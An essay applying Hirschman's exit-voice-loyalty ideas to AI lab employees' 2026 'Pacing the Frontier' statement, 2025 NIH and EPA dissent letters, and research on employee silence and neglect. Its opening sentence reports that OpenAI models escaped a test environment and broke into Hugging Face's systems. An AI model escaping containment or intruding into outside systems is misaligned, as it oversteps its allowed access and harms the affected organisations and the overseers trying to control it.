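On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the automation of AI research. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signers warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

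Reports differ on how many people signed, mainly because the number kept growing:

- **July 28:** 1,134, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.
- **July 29:** 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.
- **July 30:** 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).
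- **August 2:** 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when it had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI operation had signed. The combined share for those three companies is 4%, which is close to the share of Google's workforce that opposed Maven and far below the share of OpenAI's that demanded Altman's return.

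The signers did not threaten to leave or stop work, and they did not ask their employers to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

So many managers signed that it is hard to call this dissent against management. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and Google did not respond at first.

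OpenAI may have done more than endorse the petition. On July 30, Axios reported Altman as saying that the company had helped shape the wording. Three days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI researchers. The difference matters because drafting a petition is lobbying when a company does it, rather than researchers using their own voice.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, so support from senior leaders did not make everyone comfortable signing openly. Anthropic employees had little obvious reason to fear signing, since Amodei's name was near the top of the list. People at other companies may have been less sure how their managers would react. Others may have wanted to avoid attention online or to keep a future employer from knowing.

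The signers also disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". An OpenAI colleague signed but opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. His comment comes closest to a demand on employers, but it isn't in the statement.

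Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness was necessary and stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the statement progress but complained that it was still too mild. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Both are describing a drawback of collective voice. A larger group is harder to ignore, but it can only ask for what its most cautious members will accept, and here those members included people who run the companies.

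Staff have a reasonable case for addressing the government. If every lab believes that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, employees who defeat their own management may achieve little. A rule that binds all the labs would help more, and only governments can impose one. But employees have much less power over a government than over their employer. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made this point, contrasting the statement with the letter that brought Altman back. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public statements from credible people make it politically safer for officials to act.

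The early results fit both views. Axios reported that Altman had discussed tools for pacing AI with the White House, though a company can have such talks without a petition. On August 4, Gottheimer joined the statement's supporters in Congress (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The signers had not asked for a pause, but Bessent gave little sign that the administration wanted even the option to pause.

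Management's support may also mean little, because the statement required nothing of the companies that endorsed it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of publicly asking for one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states. To learn whether staff and management really agree, we would have to see what happens when employees ask for something that requires their own lab to spend money or time.

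*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that employees make such a demand through a coordinated work stoppage. Its author would first survey lab employees to find a conditional pledge they would sign publicly. If the pledge took effect only once enough colleagues at every major lab had joined, nobody would have to stop work alone, and no lab would lose ground to the others. This would apply the kind of threat that worked at OpenAI in 2023 to the problem the 2026 signers described. But it would also require people to give up salaries and influence for a cause they disagree about, judging by their comments.

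### Do mobile staff simply leave?

Hirschman also predicted that people with good alternatives would leave without pressing for change. The three episodes can't refute this, because anyone who looks for letters will find only the people who wrote and signed them, and will miss those who left quietly and the great majority who stayed and signed nothing.

Some evidence suggests that AI staff leave more readily than other tech workers. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. Better job prospects or more worrying products could explain the gap. The figures also don't show how many had objected before they left, and only those who left without objecting would support Hirschman's prediction.

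People often leave without stating a reason. In February 2026, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI quit within 24 hours, leaving half of the original founders at the company, and at least five other employees announced their departures (CNN, 2026). It wasn't clear why the co-founders left. They may have argued with Musk in private for months, or had no disagreement with him at all. Weng, by contrast, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. A count of resignations would not distinguish these cases.

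Staff can also both leave and speak out. Jacob Coxon, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Mowshowitz noticed that the one major lab missing from the list of signatories was xAI, which had lost many of its founders. Hirschman would expect an organization to be quiet after the people most willing to complain have left. But xAI's remaining staff may also have had more reason to fear their employer, or may have been less worried about AI. Anthropic had the highest share of signers, and its employees could find other jobs as easily as anyone in the industry. But their chief executive had also signed, which probably encouraged them more than their job offers did, since signing carried little risk of dismissal and didn't require them to threaten anything.

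## Staff with nowhere else to go who argue, and how the agenda drifts

Researchers without other offers can't pressure a director by threatening to resign, but Hirschman expected them to argue harder than anyone. Chapter 6 of his book is about members who have "nowhere else to go", such as voters at the far left or far right of a two-party system. He argued that parties couldn't take such voters for granted, contrary to what many people assumed, because people who can't escape an organization's decisions have the most to gain from changing them.

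### Hotelling's captive voters

Hirschman was replying to a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Hotelling imagined two shops on a street where everyone buys from the nearer one. Suppose the street has 100 houses and the shops stand at house 25 and house 75, so each serves 50 houses. If the first shop moves to house 45, the halfway point between the shops shifts from 50 to 60, and the first shop gains ten houses. People at its end of the street now have a longer walk, but they keep coming because the other shop is still farther away. The second shop has the same reason to move inward, and the two end up side by side in the middle.

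Hotelling thought this explained why Republicans and Democrats sounded so alike. He reasoned that a party moving toward the center gains votes there and loses none at its own extreme. Later economists objected that voters at the extremes may stay home if their party moves too far from them, which gives them some power, but only through exit.

Hirschman pointed out that even voters who will never switch or abstain can go to meetings, canvass, give money and make a great deal of trouble for leaders who ignore them. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who was well to the right of most voters, and lost heavily. Hotelling's model doesn't easily explain that choice. Hirschman argued that the party's most conservative members worked hardest to control it because they had nowhere else to go. He concluded that party leaders want to limit discontent among their members as well as win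 votes, and sometimes have to choose between the two.

A specialist whom almost nobody else would hire is in the same position within a research group as the voter at the end of the street in Hotelling's model. Suppose the director of a group that proves theorems about neural networks wants to run more experiments, because funders and job applicants like them. Hotelling's reasoning implies that the director can ignore the theorists, because they will stay regardless. Clark, Golder and Golder's game leads to the same conclusion, because an ignored theorist can only leave or put up with it.

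But theorists who stay can do many things that the game leaves out. They attend the planning meetings and interview the job candidates. They may be the only people able to check each other's proofs, and they can bring the subject up again next year. A director who has to work with them every day may give up some of the experiments for the sake of peace.

Staff with nowhere else to go have more to gain from arguing for change than colleagues with good offers, who may find even a reformed job only slightly better than the one they could move to. Fear of dismissal can still outweigh that gain, so Hirschman's argument applies best where jobs are safe.

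### Who leaves first

Chapter 4 of the book is less encouraging, because it suggests that the best critics may already have left. When a product's price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought it worth the money. Hirschman argued that a fall in quality works differently because it bothers some people far more than others. Those it bothers most may have been the keenest customers, and they can often explain exactly what has gone wrong. They will also be the first to leave if something better is available, even at a higher price.

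Customers who care most about quality will be the last to leave if the only alternative is cheaper and worse. Similarly, a careful experimenter at a group whose standards are slipping will stay and argue if every other group is sloppier, but will move to a more careful group if there is one, perhaps for less pay. A group could therefore lose its best critics because a better rival has opened, even if it hasn't become any worse.

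Having nowhere else to go makes people argue only if the decline hurts them. Some of the shippers who stayed with Nigeria's railways didn't much mind the bad service, so they had little reason to complain.

### How an agenda can narrow and then get stuck

Together, the two chapters imply that an agenda can drift toward the preferences of whoever finds it hardest to leave. This requires a director who finds complaints more troublesome than resignations, and who therefore reverses changes that hurt people who stay and complain but not changes that hurt people who leave. Such a director is plausible where staff are easy to replace, because a determined objector can take up meetings for months, while a resignation is over in a few weeks and frees a salary.

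Suppose a group of ten researchers has six specialists in one kind of mathematics and four generalists who could work in many places. Suppose also that each persistent objector causes the director 1 unit of trouble, in lost time and bad feeling, and each resignation causes 0.5 units, from having to find a replacement.

The director first considers narrowing the agenda to the mathematics, a change he or she values at 3. All four generalists dislike the idea. If they all stayed and objected, their objections would weigh 4 and the director would drop it. But two of them have better offers and leave without objecting, and the other two decide to accept the change. The total weight against it is only 1, so the director narrows the agenda and hires two more specialists, because the work now requires them.

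A few years later, a new result suggests that the mathematics won't be enough. The director wants to broaden the agenda again and values this at 7. Objections from the original six specialists would have been a burden of 6, and the director would have gone ahead. Now there are eight specialists, their objections are a burden of 8, and the director gives up the plan.

Nobody in this example set out to make the agenda permanent. The director heard almost nothing about the harm from narrowing it, because the people who minded most had left. Any attempt to undo the change then met loud, well-informed opposition. A visitor who found eight people out of ten in favor of the agenda might reasonably take that as evidence for it.

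The agenda narrows here only because the specialists are the ones who can't leave. In a company whose engineers get constant offers and whose policy researchers get none, the same process would protect the policy researchers' projects. Hiring also matters, because if the director had replaced the two generalists with other generalists, only six people would have objected to the later change, and it would have gone through.

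### When captive staff can't hold the agenda in place

The example assumes that objections are a loss to the director. *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay written for the fiftieth anniversary of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, finds the same weakness in the book, in that Hirschman optimistically assumed governments and firms would heed people who pressed for change. If each objection is a loss of only 0.2, the objections of all eight specialists add up to 1.6, and the director broadens the agenda without much difficulty. Resignations could also be a larger loss. If replacing each generalist had meant a loss of 2, narrowing the agenda would have meant a loss of 4, and the director would have left it alone. The best-known researchers at frontier labs are similarly hard to replace, so drift of this kind seems more likely in small single-agenda organizations.

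The specialists must also expect to lose from the change. Some could learn the new methods within a few months, and others might accept a promise that the group will keep a small theory team. The director in the example needs to win over only two of the eight to get the total below 7.

A funder can override all of them. Small research nonprofits often depend on a few large donors. Suppose one says it will withdraw unless the group broadens its agenda, and losing the money would leave the director 10 worse off. Broadening is now worth 17 to the director, and eight objectors can't prevent it. The specialists may even stop objecting, since they would be worse off if the group closed. A donor who paid specifically for the mathematics would have the opposite effect. Captive staff therefore probably have the most influence where funding is secure, for example in a group with a long grant and few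 conditions.

### Wanting reform and resisting it

The specialists in the example only resist change, but captive staff also have good reasons to demand it. A theorist who expects to spend ten more years at a group has a greater stake in its success than a colleague who will leave by spring. The theorist may press hard to correct a flawed argument or remove an incompetent manager, since the group would still need the theorist's skills afterward. The same theorist may fight just as hard against replacing theorems with experiments, because the group might no longer need those skills. Some specialists will also resist because they think the agenda is right, which is often why they chose that specialty.

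The most persistent critic of a group's methods can also be the firmest defender of its agenda. A director who notices only the constant complaints may wrongly expect this person to support changing the agenda too.

Matolcsi doesn't fit this account of self-interest. When he felt captive at ARC, he tried to show that its program was unsound, though he might have lost his job if he had succeeded. Having nowhere else to go may affect how hard people argue without determining which side they take.

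### Government scientists in 2025

In June 2025, American government scientists sent two public letters of protest to the heads of their agencies. The letters allow a rough test of whether staff with nowhere else to go speak up. Many of the scientists probably had poor alternatives. For example, the job of a program officer who oversees research grants in one field of medicine hardly exists outside large funders. The Trump administration was also cutting the university research that might otherwise have employed these scientists. But we have to infer the signers' job prospects, because nobody measured them.

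On June 9, more than 300 current and former workers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sent the *Bethesda Declaration* to its director, Jay Bhattacharya. They wrote that NIH had ended 2,100 grants worth about $9.5 billion since January. They asked Bhattacharya to restore grants ended for political reasons, respect independent peer review and reinstate dismissed staff. Many of them had already raised these concerns with NIH's leaders, without success.

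The signers had some reason to hope Bhattacharya would listen. In his confirmation hearings, he had called dissent "the very essence of science" (Ellgren, 2025). They modeled their letter on the Great Barrington Declaration, in which he and others had opposed COVID lockdowns in 2020.

Most of them still hid their identities. A copy of the letter and its signatures appears in 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025), published by a network of current and former NIH workers. About 90 of the staff on the main list gave their names, and well over 200 signed as "Anonymous" or used initials or a pseudonym. The list also marks people who had lost their jobs during probation, the trial period for new employees, and people under notice of layoff. The share who gave their names differs a good deal between these groups:

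- **Already dismissed during probation:** about half of roughly 30 people.
- **Under notice of layoff:** about one in seven of nearly 50.
- **Everyone else:** about a quarter.

People who had already lost their NIH jobs were the most open. One of them, Anna Culbertson, had gone on leave in February and lost her job in May, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Rallying for Science* (2025). She signed by name and later organized a rally. Staff with layoff notices were the most guarded, perhaps because they still hoped to keep their jobs. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that fear of reprisal had a large effect on who spoke openly. The most open group had already left and was pressing NIH from outside, so the pattern doesn't show that being unable to leave makes people speak.

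The signers' job titles don't clearly support Hirschman either. Roughly 18 of the named signers were program officers, and about as many were students or research fellows in temporary training posts. The trainees had no permanent job at NIH to defend and more time to change careers, although the grant cuts threatened the academic jobs many of them presumably wanted.

NIH employed roughly 20,000 people at the time, so fewer than 2% signed. Nearly 4% of Google's employees, who could change jobs much more easily, had signed the letter against Project Maven. The NIH signers were probably taking a greater risk, but if having nowhere else to go had a strong effect on its own, we might expect a larger share of NIH staff to sign.

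Three weeks later, on June 30, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a *Declaration of Dissent*, which accused the administration of undermining the agency's mission and ignoring scientific expertise. It had 620 signatures, according to CBS News' *EPA puts 139 employees on leave*. Eos reported that the list at first identified more than 300 signers as EPA staff. Of these, 170 gave their names, which is more than half, compared with about a quarter at NIH. As far as anyone knew, NIH had not punished its signers by then, which may have reassured EPA staff.

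On July 3 the EPA put 139 employees on leave and began an investigation, against the advice of its own lawyers. By that afternoon the public list showed every signer as anonymous. *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) describes emails in which one of the lawyers warned on July 2 that action against the signers "would present significant legal risk". It was published by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that represents some of the dismissed staff.

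A spokesperson said the EPA had a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who used their positions to undermine the will of voters, Newsday reported. In one dismissal notice, the EPA (2025) told a signer that arguments based on free speech and whistleblower law did "not outweigh the seriousness of your offense".

Counts of the punishments vary. In a letter to the EPA's administrator (Senator Van Hollen's office, 2026), 22 senators wrote that the agency had fired 20 people, seven of them on probation, and suspended the rest. The seven sued in the summer of 2026. Their lawyers argue that the EPA chose them because probationary staff could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. The lawyers also say that most signers with stronger protection received only a two-week suspension or a reprimand (Kaeding, 2026, *Former EPA staff sue over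 First Amendment firings*).

Job protection therefore seems to have made the punishment milder, but by the senators' figures 13 of the 20 people the EPA fired were past probation. Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025) reported that six dismissed employees took their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025. An employment lawyer quoted in E&E News' *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* thought the internal emails would help the employees but not guarantee a win.

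The protections were also in dispute. The EPA later ended its contract with its staff union, and the union claims the agency did so partly to make signers easier to discipline (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). In October 2026, a federal judge in a separate case rejected the administration's argument that civil service law improperly limits the president's power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). A scientist who signed in June 2025 would have had trouble predicting how much the law would protect them.

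Agencies under similar laws have treated dissenting staff differently. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) compares five agencies. NASA and the National Science Foundation did not discipline staff who signed similar letters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them.

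Most signers at NIH suffered no reprisal, but one, apparently Jenna Norton, spent about six months on paid leave before returning to work. Norton was a program officer who had helped organize the declaration. 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Program Officer Placed on Administrative Leave Without Explanation* (2025) dates the start of her leave to November 13, her first day back after a government shutdown. She had also criticized the administration during the shutdown, according to Michigan Public's *She criticized President Trump during the shutdown* (2025), so the declaration may not have been the only cause. Broadly similar employment law covered career staff at all five agencies, which suggests that the severity of the reprisals depended mostly on who was in charge.

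Neither letter seems to have changed much policy. A year later, the NIH organizers were still documenting the damage in 27 UNIHTED's *Bethesda Declaration* (2026), and they warned that a proposed federal rule would write the policies into regulation. Like the specialists in the worked example, these scientists were resisting a change to their agency's agenda. There were hundreds of them, but the heads of both agencies answered to a president who wanted the change. Staff complaints would have harmed these leaders much less than defying him, just as eight objectors could not outweigh a funder.

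### Poor alternatives or legal protection?

Poor job prospects elsewhere may help explain why these scientists protested instead of resigning, but they don't explain why so few protested, or why so many of those who did hid their names. Legal protection probably encouraged some career staff to sign, but it can't be the whole explanation, because probationary employees and trainees signed without it.

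The subject of the letters may have mattered as much as either. The signers believed the new policies endangered public health, and Hirschman thought speaking up for that kind of cause could be its own reward. One of the fired EPA biologists told Kaeding that signing had not been wrong, and wanted the old job back because the work felt meaningful.

To separate these causes, we would need to compare people with the same legal protection but different job prospects. NIH employs statisticians whom hospitals and drug companies would be glad to hire, and program officers whose experience is useful mainly to NIH. If Hirschman is right, the program officers should have signed at a higher rate. We can't test this with the list because many of the anonymous signers gave no job title.

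## Staff who stay and say nothing

Dissatisfied members decide whether to stay or leave, and also whether to speak or keep silent. In *Review Article*, a detailed critique of the internal logic of Hirschman's book, Barry (1974) objected that Hirschman had merged these two choices. Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, so a reader could easily assume that members who don't leave will complain.

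Suppose a researcher believes that her group's safety benchmark rewards AI models for sounding cautious instead of for being safe. She could respond in four ways:

| | Speaks | Keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | She shows her evidence at a group meeting and goes on working there | She keeps running the benchmark and tells nobody what she thinks of it |
| **Leaves** | She resigns and publishes her criticism | She takes another job and says it is closer to home |

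*Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing* (2008) reports a survey of 330 management accountants about what they would do if they discovered wrongdoing at work. They were more inclined to leave if the wrongdoing was serious and if they expected retaliation for reporting it, and less inclined to leave if they thought a report would work. Fear of retaliation may therefore lead some accountants to leave, but those with no other job to go to would presumably stay and keep quiet.

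### Neglect

A silent researcher may work as hard as before or may start to coast. Hirschman had no term for coasting. Rusbult, Zembrodt and Gunn called it neglect in a 1982 study of romantic relationships, where an unhappy partner may stop paying attention without leaving or complaining. In 1983 Dan Farrell applied the idea to dissatisfied employees. He used multidimensional scaling, a technique that places behaviors closer together on a map the more alike people judge them to be.

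*Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) classifies the four responses along two dimensions. Exit and voice are active, while loyalty and neglect are passive. Voice and loyalty are constructive, while exit and neglect are destructive. "Constructive" refers only to the employee's relationship with the employer, so a resignation that ended a dangerous project would still count as destructive.

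This scheme changed the meaning of loyalty, which for Hirschman was an attachment that could make people complain more. Rusbult and colleagues use the word for waiting patiently for things to improve, and speaking well of the organization in the meantime, instead of complaining. "Loyal waiting" is a clearer name for this behavior.

Their examples of neglect are lateness, needless sick days, careless mistakes and doing personal business at work. In a research group, neglect might mean running every planned experiment but never asking what the results mean. Neglect can also be an early stage of exit. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) treats exit partly as psychological detachment from the organization, which can begin while the person still works there.

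### Do poor alternatives make people speak?

Rusbult and colleagues predicted that good alternatives would encourage both exit and voice, by giving employees a reason to act and some power to bring about change. They expected people without good alternatives to wait loyally or neglect their work, which is nearly the opposite of what Hirschman expected from people with nowhere else to go.

They tested this in 1983 by mailing questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications company, and got 473 back. The typical respondent was about 41 and had little education beyond high school. The questions about alternatives covered recent job offers, local demand for the person's skills and how hard it would be to find similar pay elsewhere. The voice questions asked whether people discussed problems with their employer, had tried to change working conditions, had ever gone to an outside body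 such as the union, and would blow the whistle if necessary.

The results in the table are standardized coefficients. A value of 0.28 means that an employee one standard deviation above average on the predictor scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the response, with the other two predictors held constant. An asterisk marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Exit | Voice | Loyal waiting | Neglect |
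|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alternatives | 0.23* | 0.28* | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Greater investment in the job | −0.12* | 0.16* | 0.05 | −0.12* |
| Higher job satisfaction | −0.43* | −0.07 | 0.33* | −0.11* |

People who thought they could find another job spoke up more, and those who thought they couldn't were no more likely to neglect their work. But the three predictors together explained only about 8% of the variation in voice and under 3% of the variation in neglect, compared with about a third of the variation in exit.

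"Investment" in these studies combines what people had put into the job with what they would lose by leaving, such as friends and retirement money. The questionnaire covered both, so we can't tell from the result whether people speak up because of past sacrifices or because of what they could still lose.

A captive specialist usually has a large investment, which raises voice, and poor alternatives, which lower it. For someone one standard deviation above average on investment and one below on alternatives, the coefficients predict slightly less voice than average (0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12) and nearly average neglect. The clearest prediction is that this person won't be looking for another job.

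A survey can't show that having good alternatives causes people to speak up, because confident employees may both speak up more and rate their own prospects more highly. Rusbult and colleagues addressed this in two experiments by choosing at random who had good alternatives.

In one of them, 128 students imagined working in an office where a senior manager had just overruled their plan for a report. Some read that they had an attractive offer from another company, and others that they had a poor one. The attractive offer raised the average voice score from 6.2 to 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and the exit score from 2.4 to 5.7. Loyal waiting fell from 4.9 to 3.9, and neglect barely changed. Students who had liked the imaginary job before the problem arose were slightly more inclined to speak up and much more inclined to wait.

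In the other experiment, 80 students worked in a mock newsroom, decoding reports for a supervisor whose feedback grew harsher over three sessions. They could later switch to another task, which paid well for half of them and badly for the rest. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor:

| Memo | Good alternative (40 students) | Poor alternative (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
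| Asks to transfer | 16 | 8 |
| Suggests changes | 11 | 12 |
| Is content to stay | 6 | 7 |
| Has lost enthusiasm but will continue | 7 | 13 |

This was the closest the researchers came to measuring behavior, and the quality of the alternative made no real difference to voice. More students with a poor alternative chose the memo about lost enthusiasm, but the numbers are small enough for that to be chance. Each student could also send only one memo, so someone who wanted to transfer and had complaints about the feedback had to choose between them, which is the confusion Barry had objected to.

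*Exploring the exit, voice, loyalty, and neglect typology* (Farrell and Rusbult, 1992) combined five studies. Employees with better job alternatives showed more exit, more voice and less neglect. They were also expected to be less likely to wait loyally, but this was one of two predictions, out of twelve, that were not well supported. One reason may be the data from a 1979 survey of US federal employees, used in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* (Rusbult and Lowery, 1985), in which people with better alternatives were more likely to wait loyally.

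Poor alternatives therefore predict less voice in most of this research. They predict more neglect in only some studies, and the findings conflict on whether they increase or decrease loyal waiting. This is evidence against Hirschman's view that people who can't leave argue hardest, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The five studies in the meta-analysis came from one circle of collaborators, and most participants answered questions about ordinary complaints such as pay and supervision. None of the studies described here looked separately at people with almost no alternatives, who might stay silent because they risk dismissal.

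### Patience or resignation?

Some of the confusion about loyal waiting comes from the questions used to measure it. One item in the 1988 experiments was "I would patiently wait for the problem to disappear." A researcher who trusts the director and expects the next results to settle the matter would agree, but so might one who gave up on the director a year ago and has nowhere else to go. The company survey also asked whether the people in charge generally know what they are doing, and these two researchers would give opposite answers. A scale that adds up both kinds of items would give the trusting researcher a high score and the resigned one a middling score, making resignation look like a milder form of loyalty.

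*Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Roberts, 2004) reports that the loyalty and voice scales in earlier studies had reliabilities between 0.41 and 0.77. A value near 1 means answers to the items rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. If the items don't measure the same thing, a weak link between alternatives and loyalty may be due to the scale.

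According to Roberts, Michael Withey and William Cooper's 1989 study of graduate students and accountants measured locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them. Those who believed they had control were more likely to use voice and less likely to leave, neglect their work or wait loyally. The "loyal" employees therefore tended to feel they had little control, which suggests that the scale was picking up resignation to their situation more than faith in the organization.

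In 1992 Withey and Cooper tried to separate passive loyalty, which is patient waiting, from active loyalty, such as doing more than the job requires. The reliabilities of the two measures were still only 0.59 and 0.53. Roberts dropped active loyalty, arguing that unhappy employees would not naturally respond to a problem by doing extra work. That may be less true of researchers who believe in the mission. A researcher who doubts a project might work late on it because colleagues depend on the results.

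Voice also needed splitting. Mariët Hagedoorn and colleagues, whose 1999 study Roberts describes, distinguished considerate voice, in which employees look for a solution that suits both sides, from aggressive voice, in which they try to win. Both scales were reliable. Employees who were satisfied with their supervisor used more considerate voice (a correlation of 0.43) and less aggressive voice (−0.42). A single voice score would have hidden this because the two effects would have canceled out.

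In the 1983 company survey, alternatives and voice correlated at only 0.25. The scales differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a researcher's relationship with the director may matter more than the job market. Temperament may matter too. In Roberts' own survey of 156 professionals, personality traits such as self-control and extraversion predicted neglect and both kinds of voice better than the job situation did. The job situation, which included alternatives, better predicted exit and loyal waiting.

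Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's ideas and found the results somewhat disappointing. They thought researchers had to separate different aspects of exit, voice and loyalty before testing how one affects another. For research groups, the most useful distinction may be between people who are waiting for evidence and people who have stopped looking at it.

### Fear, futility and concern for others

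Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, rejected the idea that silence is simply the absence of voice. They classified silence by its motive:

- **Acquiescent silence** comes from resignation. A theorist has raised the same gap in a proof at three planning meetings, nothing changed, and she doesn't bring it up at the fourth.
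- **Defensive silence** comes from fear. A new hire notices the gap but is still on probation, and the director wrote the proof.
- **Prosocial silence** comes from concern for other people. A senior researcher says nothing in front of a visiting funder because the grant pays two junior colleagues.

All three would look the same in the minutes of a meeting, but they should respond differently to a better job offer. The new hire may start to speak, because an offer makes dismissal less frightening. The offer would change the theorist's behavior only if it made the director more willing to listen. It should make little difference to the senior researcher, whose silence was never about their own job.

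Anonymity could also help distinguish the reasons for silence. Frightened staff have a reason to answer an anonymous survey, while those who think complaints are useless may not bother. The many government scientists who signed the *Bethesda Declaration* anonymously were presumably afraid but had not concluded that protest was pointless. Someone protecting colleagues might tell the director everything in private but say nothing to the funder.

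Later researchers found more motives. In *Employee silence motives*, Brinsfield (2013) identified six, starting from employees' written explanations. They included self-doubt, disengagement and a wish to protect relationships. Knoll and colleagues (2021) measured four in 8,222 people across 33 countries, adding selfishness to fear, resignation and concern for others. A selfish researcher might keep quiet about a flaw in a rival team's plan and publish the correction later.

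Self-doubt probably matters more in research than in most jobs. An underpaid employee knows it, but a junior researcher who can't see why the agenda should work may have found a real flaw or may have missed something everyone else understood in their first month. Asking could reveal either. If each person assumes the others understand, a group can stay quiet about a problem most of its members have noticed.

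Kunasz (2022) contrasts this attention to individual motives with an older approach, which treats silence as a property of the organization. Both approaches seem necessary here. The junior researcher's reason for staying quiet is personal, but it gets stronger each time nobody else at the meeting asks the question.

### What silence looks like in research

The surveys' signs of neglect don't suit research very well. Many researchers have no fixed hours, so lateness means little. An experiment can fail because the idea was bad or because nobody tried hard to make it work, and a director may need many months to tell which. An employee who wanted to do the minimum could keep choosing safe, small tasks within the official program and report steady progress on all of them.

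Private side projects are harder to classify. Suppose a researcher spends two days a week on a method she thinks is more promising and tells her manager it is background reading. She is neglecting the group's agenda, though she may be working harder on the problem the group exists to solve. If the method succeeds, she will have better evidence for changing the agenda than any argument could provide. If it fails, nobody will learn that she tried it or that she had lost faith in the official plan.

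Doubts kept out of papers do damage outside the organization. A researcher can truthfully report that a technique worked on three small models and leave out her belief that it will fail on large ones. Reviewers are unlikely to object, because she has no experiment to support the belief. Other groups may then spend a year building on the technique, and a funder may conclude from the paper that the team is confident.

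However, missing work does not prove that someone is hiding doubts. Matolcsi's colleagues already knew he was skeptical of ARC's plans when he kept putting off his public explanations of them, though an outsider might have suspected quiet resistance.

### Money, visas and rank

The nearest direct evidence comes from software engineers. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 of them about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21. The researchers recruited through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, so respondents were probably more troubled than average. The replies show how people ended up saying nothing, but not how common any response is.

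Some engineers refused covertly, by doing the work badly or not at all. One, whose employer wanted to get around spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor version and put little energy into it. Another "pretended to complete the task but didn't". Rusbult and colleagues would count this as neglect, a passive response, but deliberately sabotaging a product doesn't seem passive. Widder and colleagues found that people did this when they felt powerless, and that many of them were looking for another job at the same time.

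One machine learning researcher raised his ethical concerns with his managers but presented them in practical terms. He worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance, and he argued that the team didn't have enough staff to build it. The project moved to a simpler system that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Leaving out the real objection altogether would be riskier. A researcher who tells a director that an agenda needs too much computing power, when she thinks it is wrong, may win the argument and then see the agenda return after the next grant.

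An engineer at a payday lender objected to the company's whole business and saw no point in speaking up. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said. The founders could have resolved it only by closing the company. A safety researcher who thinks no company should build more powerful AI has the same problem, and may keep quiet at work without being afraid of anyone.

How much risk people could take depended on money. Respondents mentioned families, high prices and medical conditions as reasons for not acting, and savings or a lack of dependents as reasons they could. One interviewee no longer needed his salary after receiving life insurance money when his father died. Another objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and suggested a fix. His manager scolded him for speaking out of turn with the client and threatened to fire him. His parents had promised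 he would not end up on the street, and he resigned. In later jobs he avoided getting too involved, so that leaving would be easier if someone asked him to do something unethical again.

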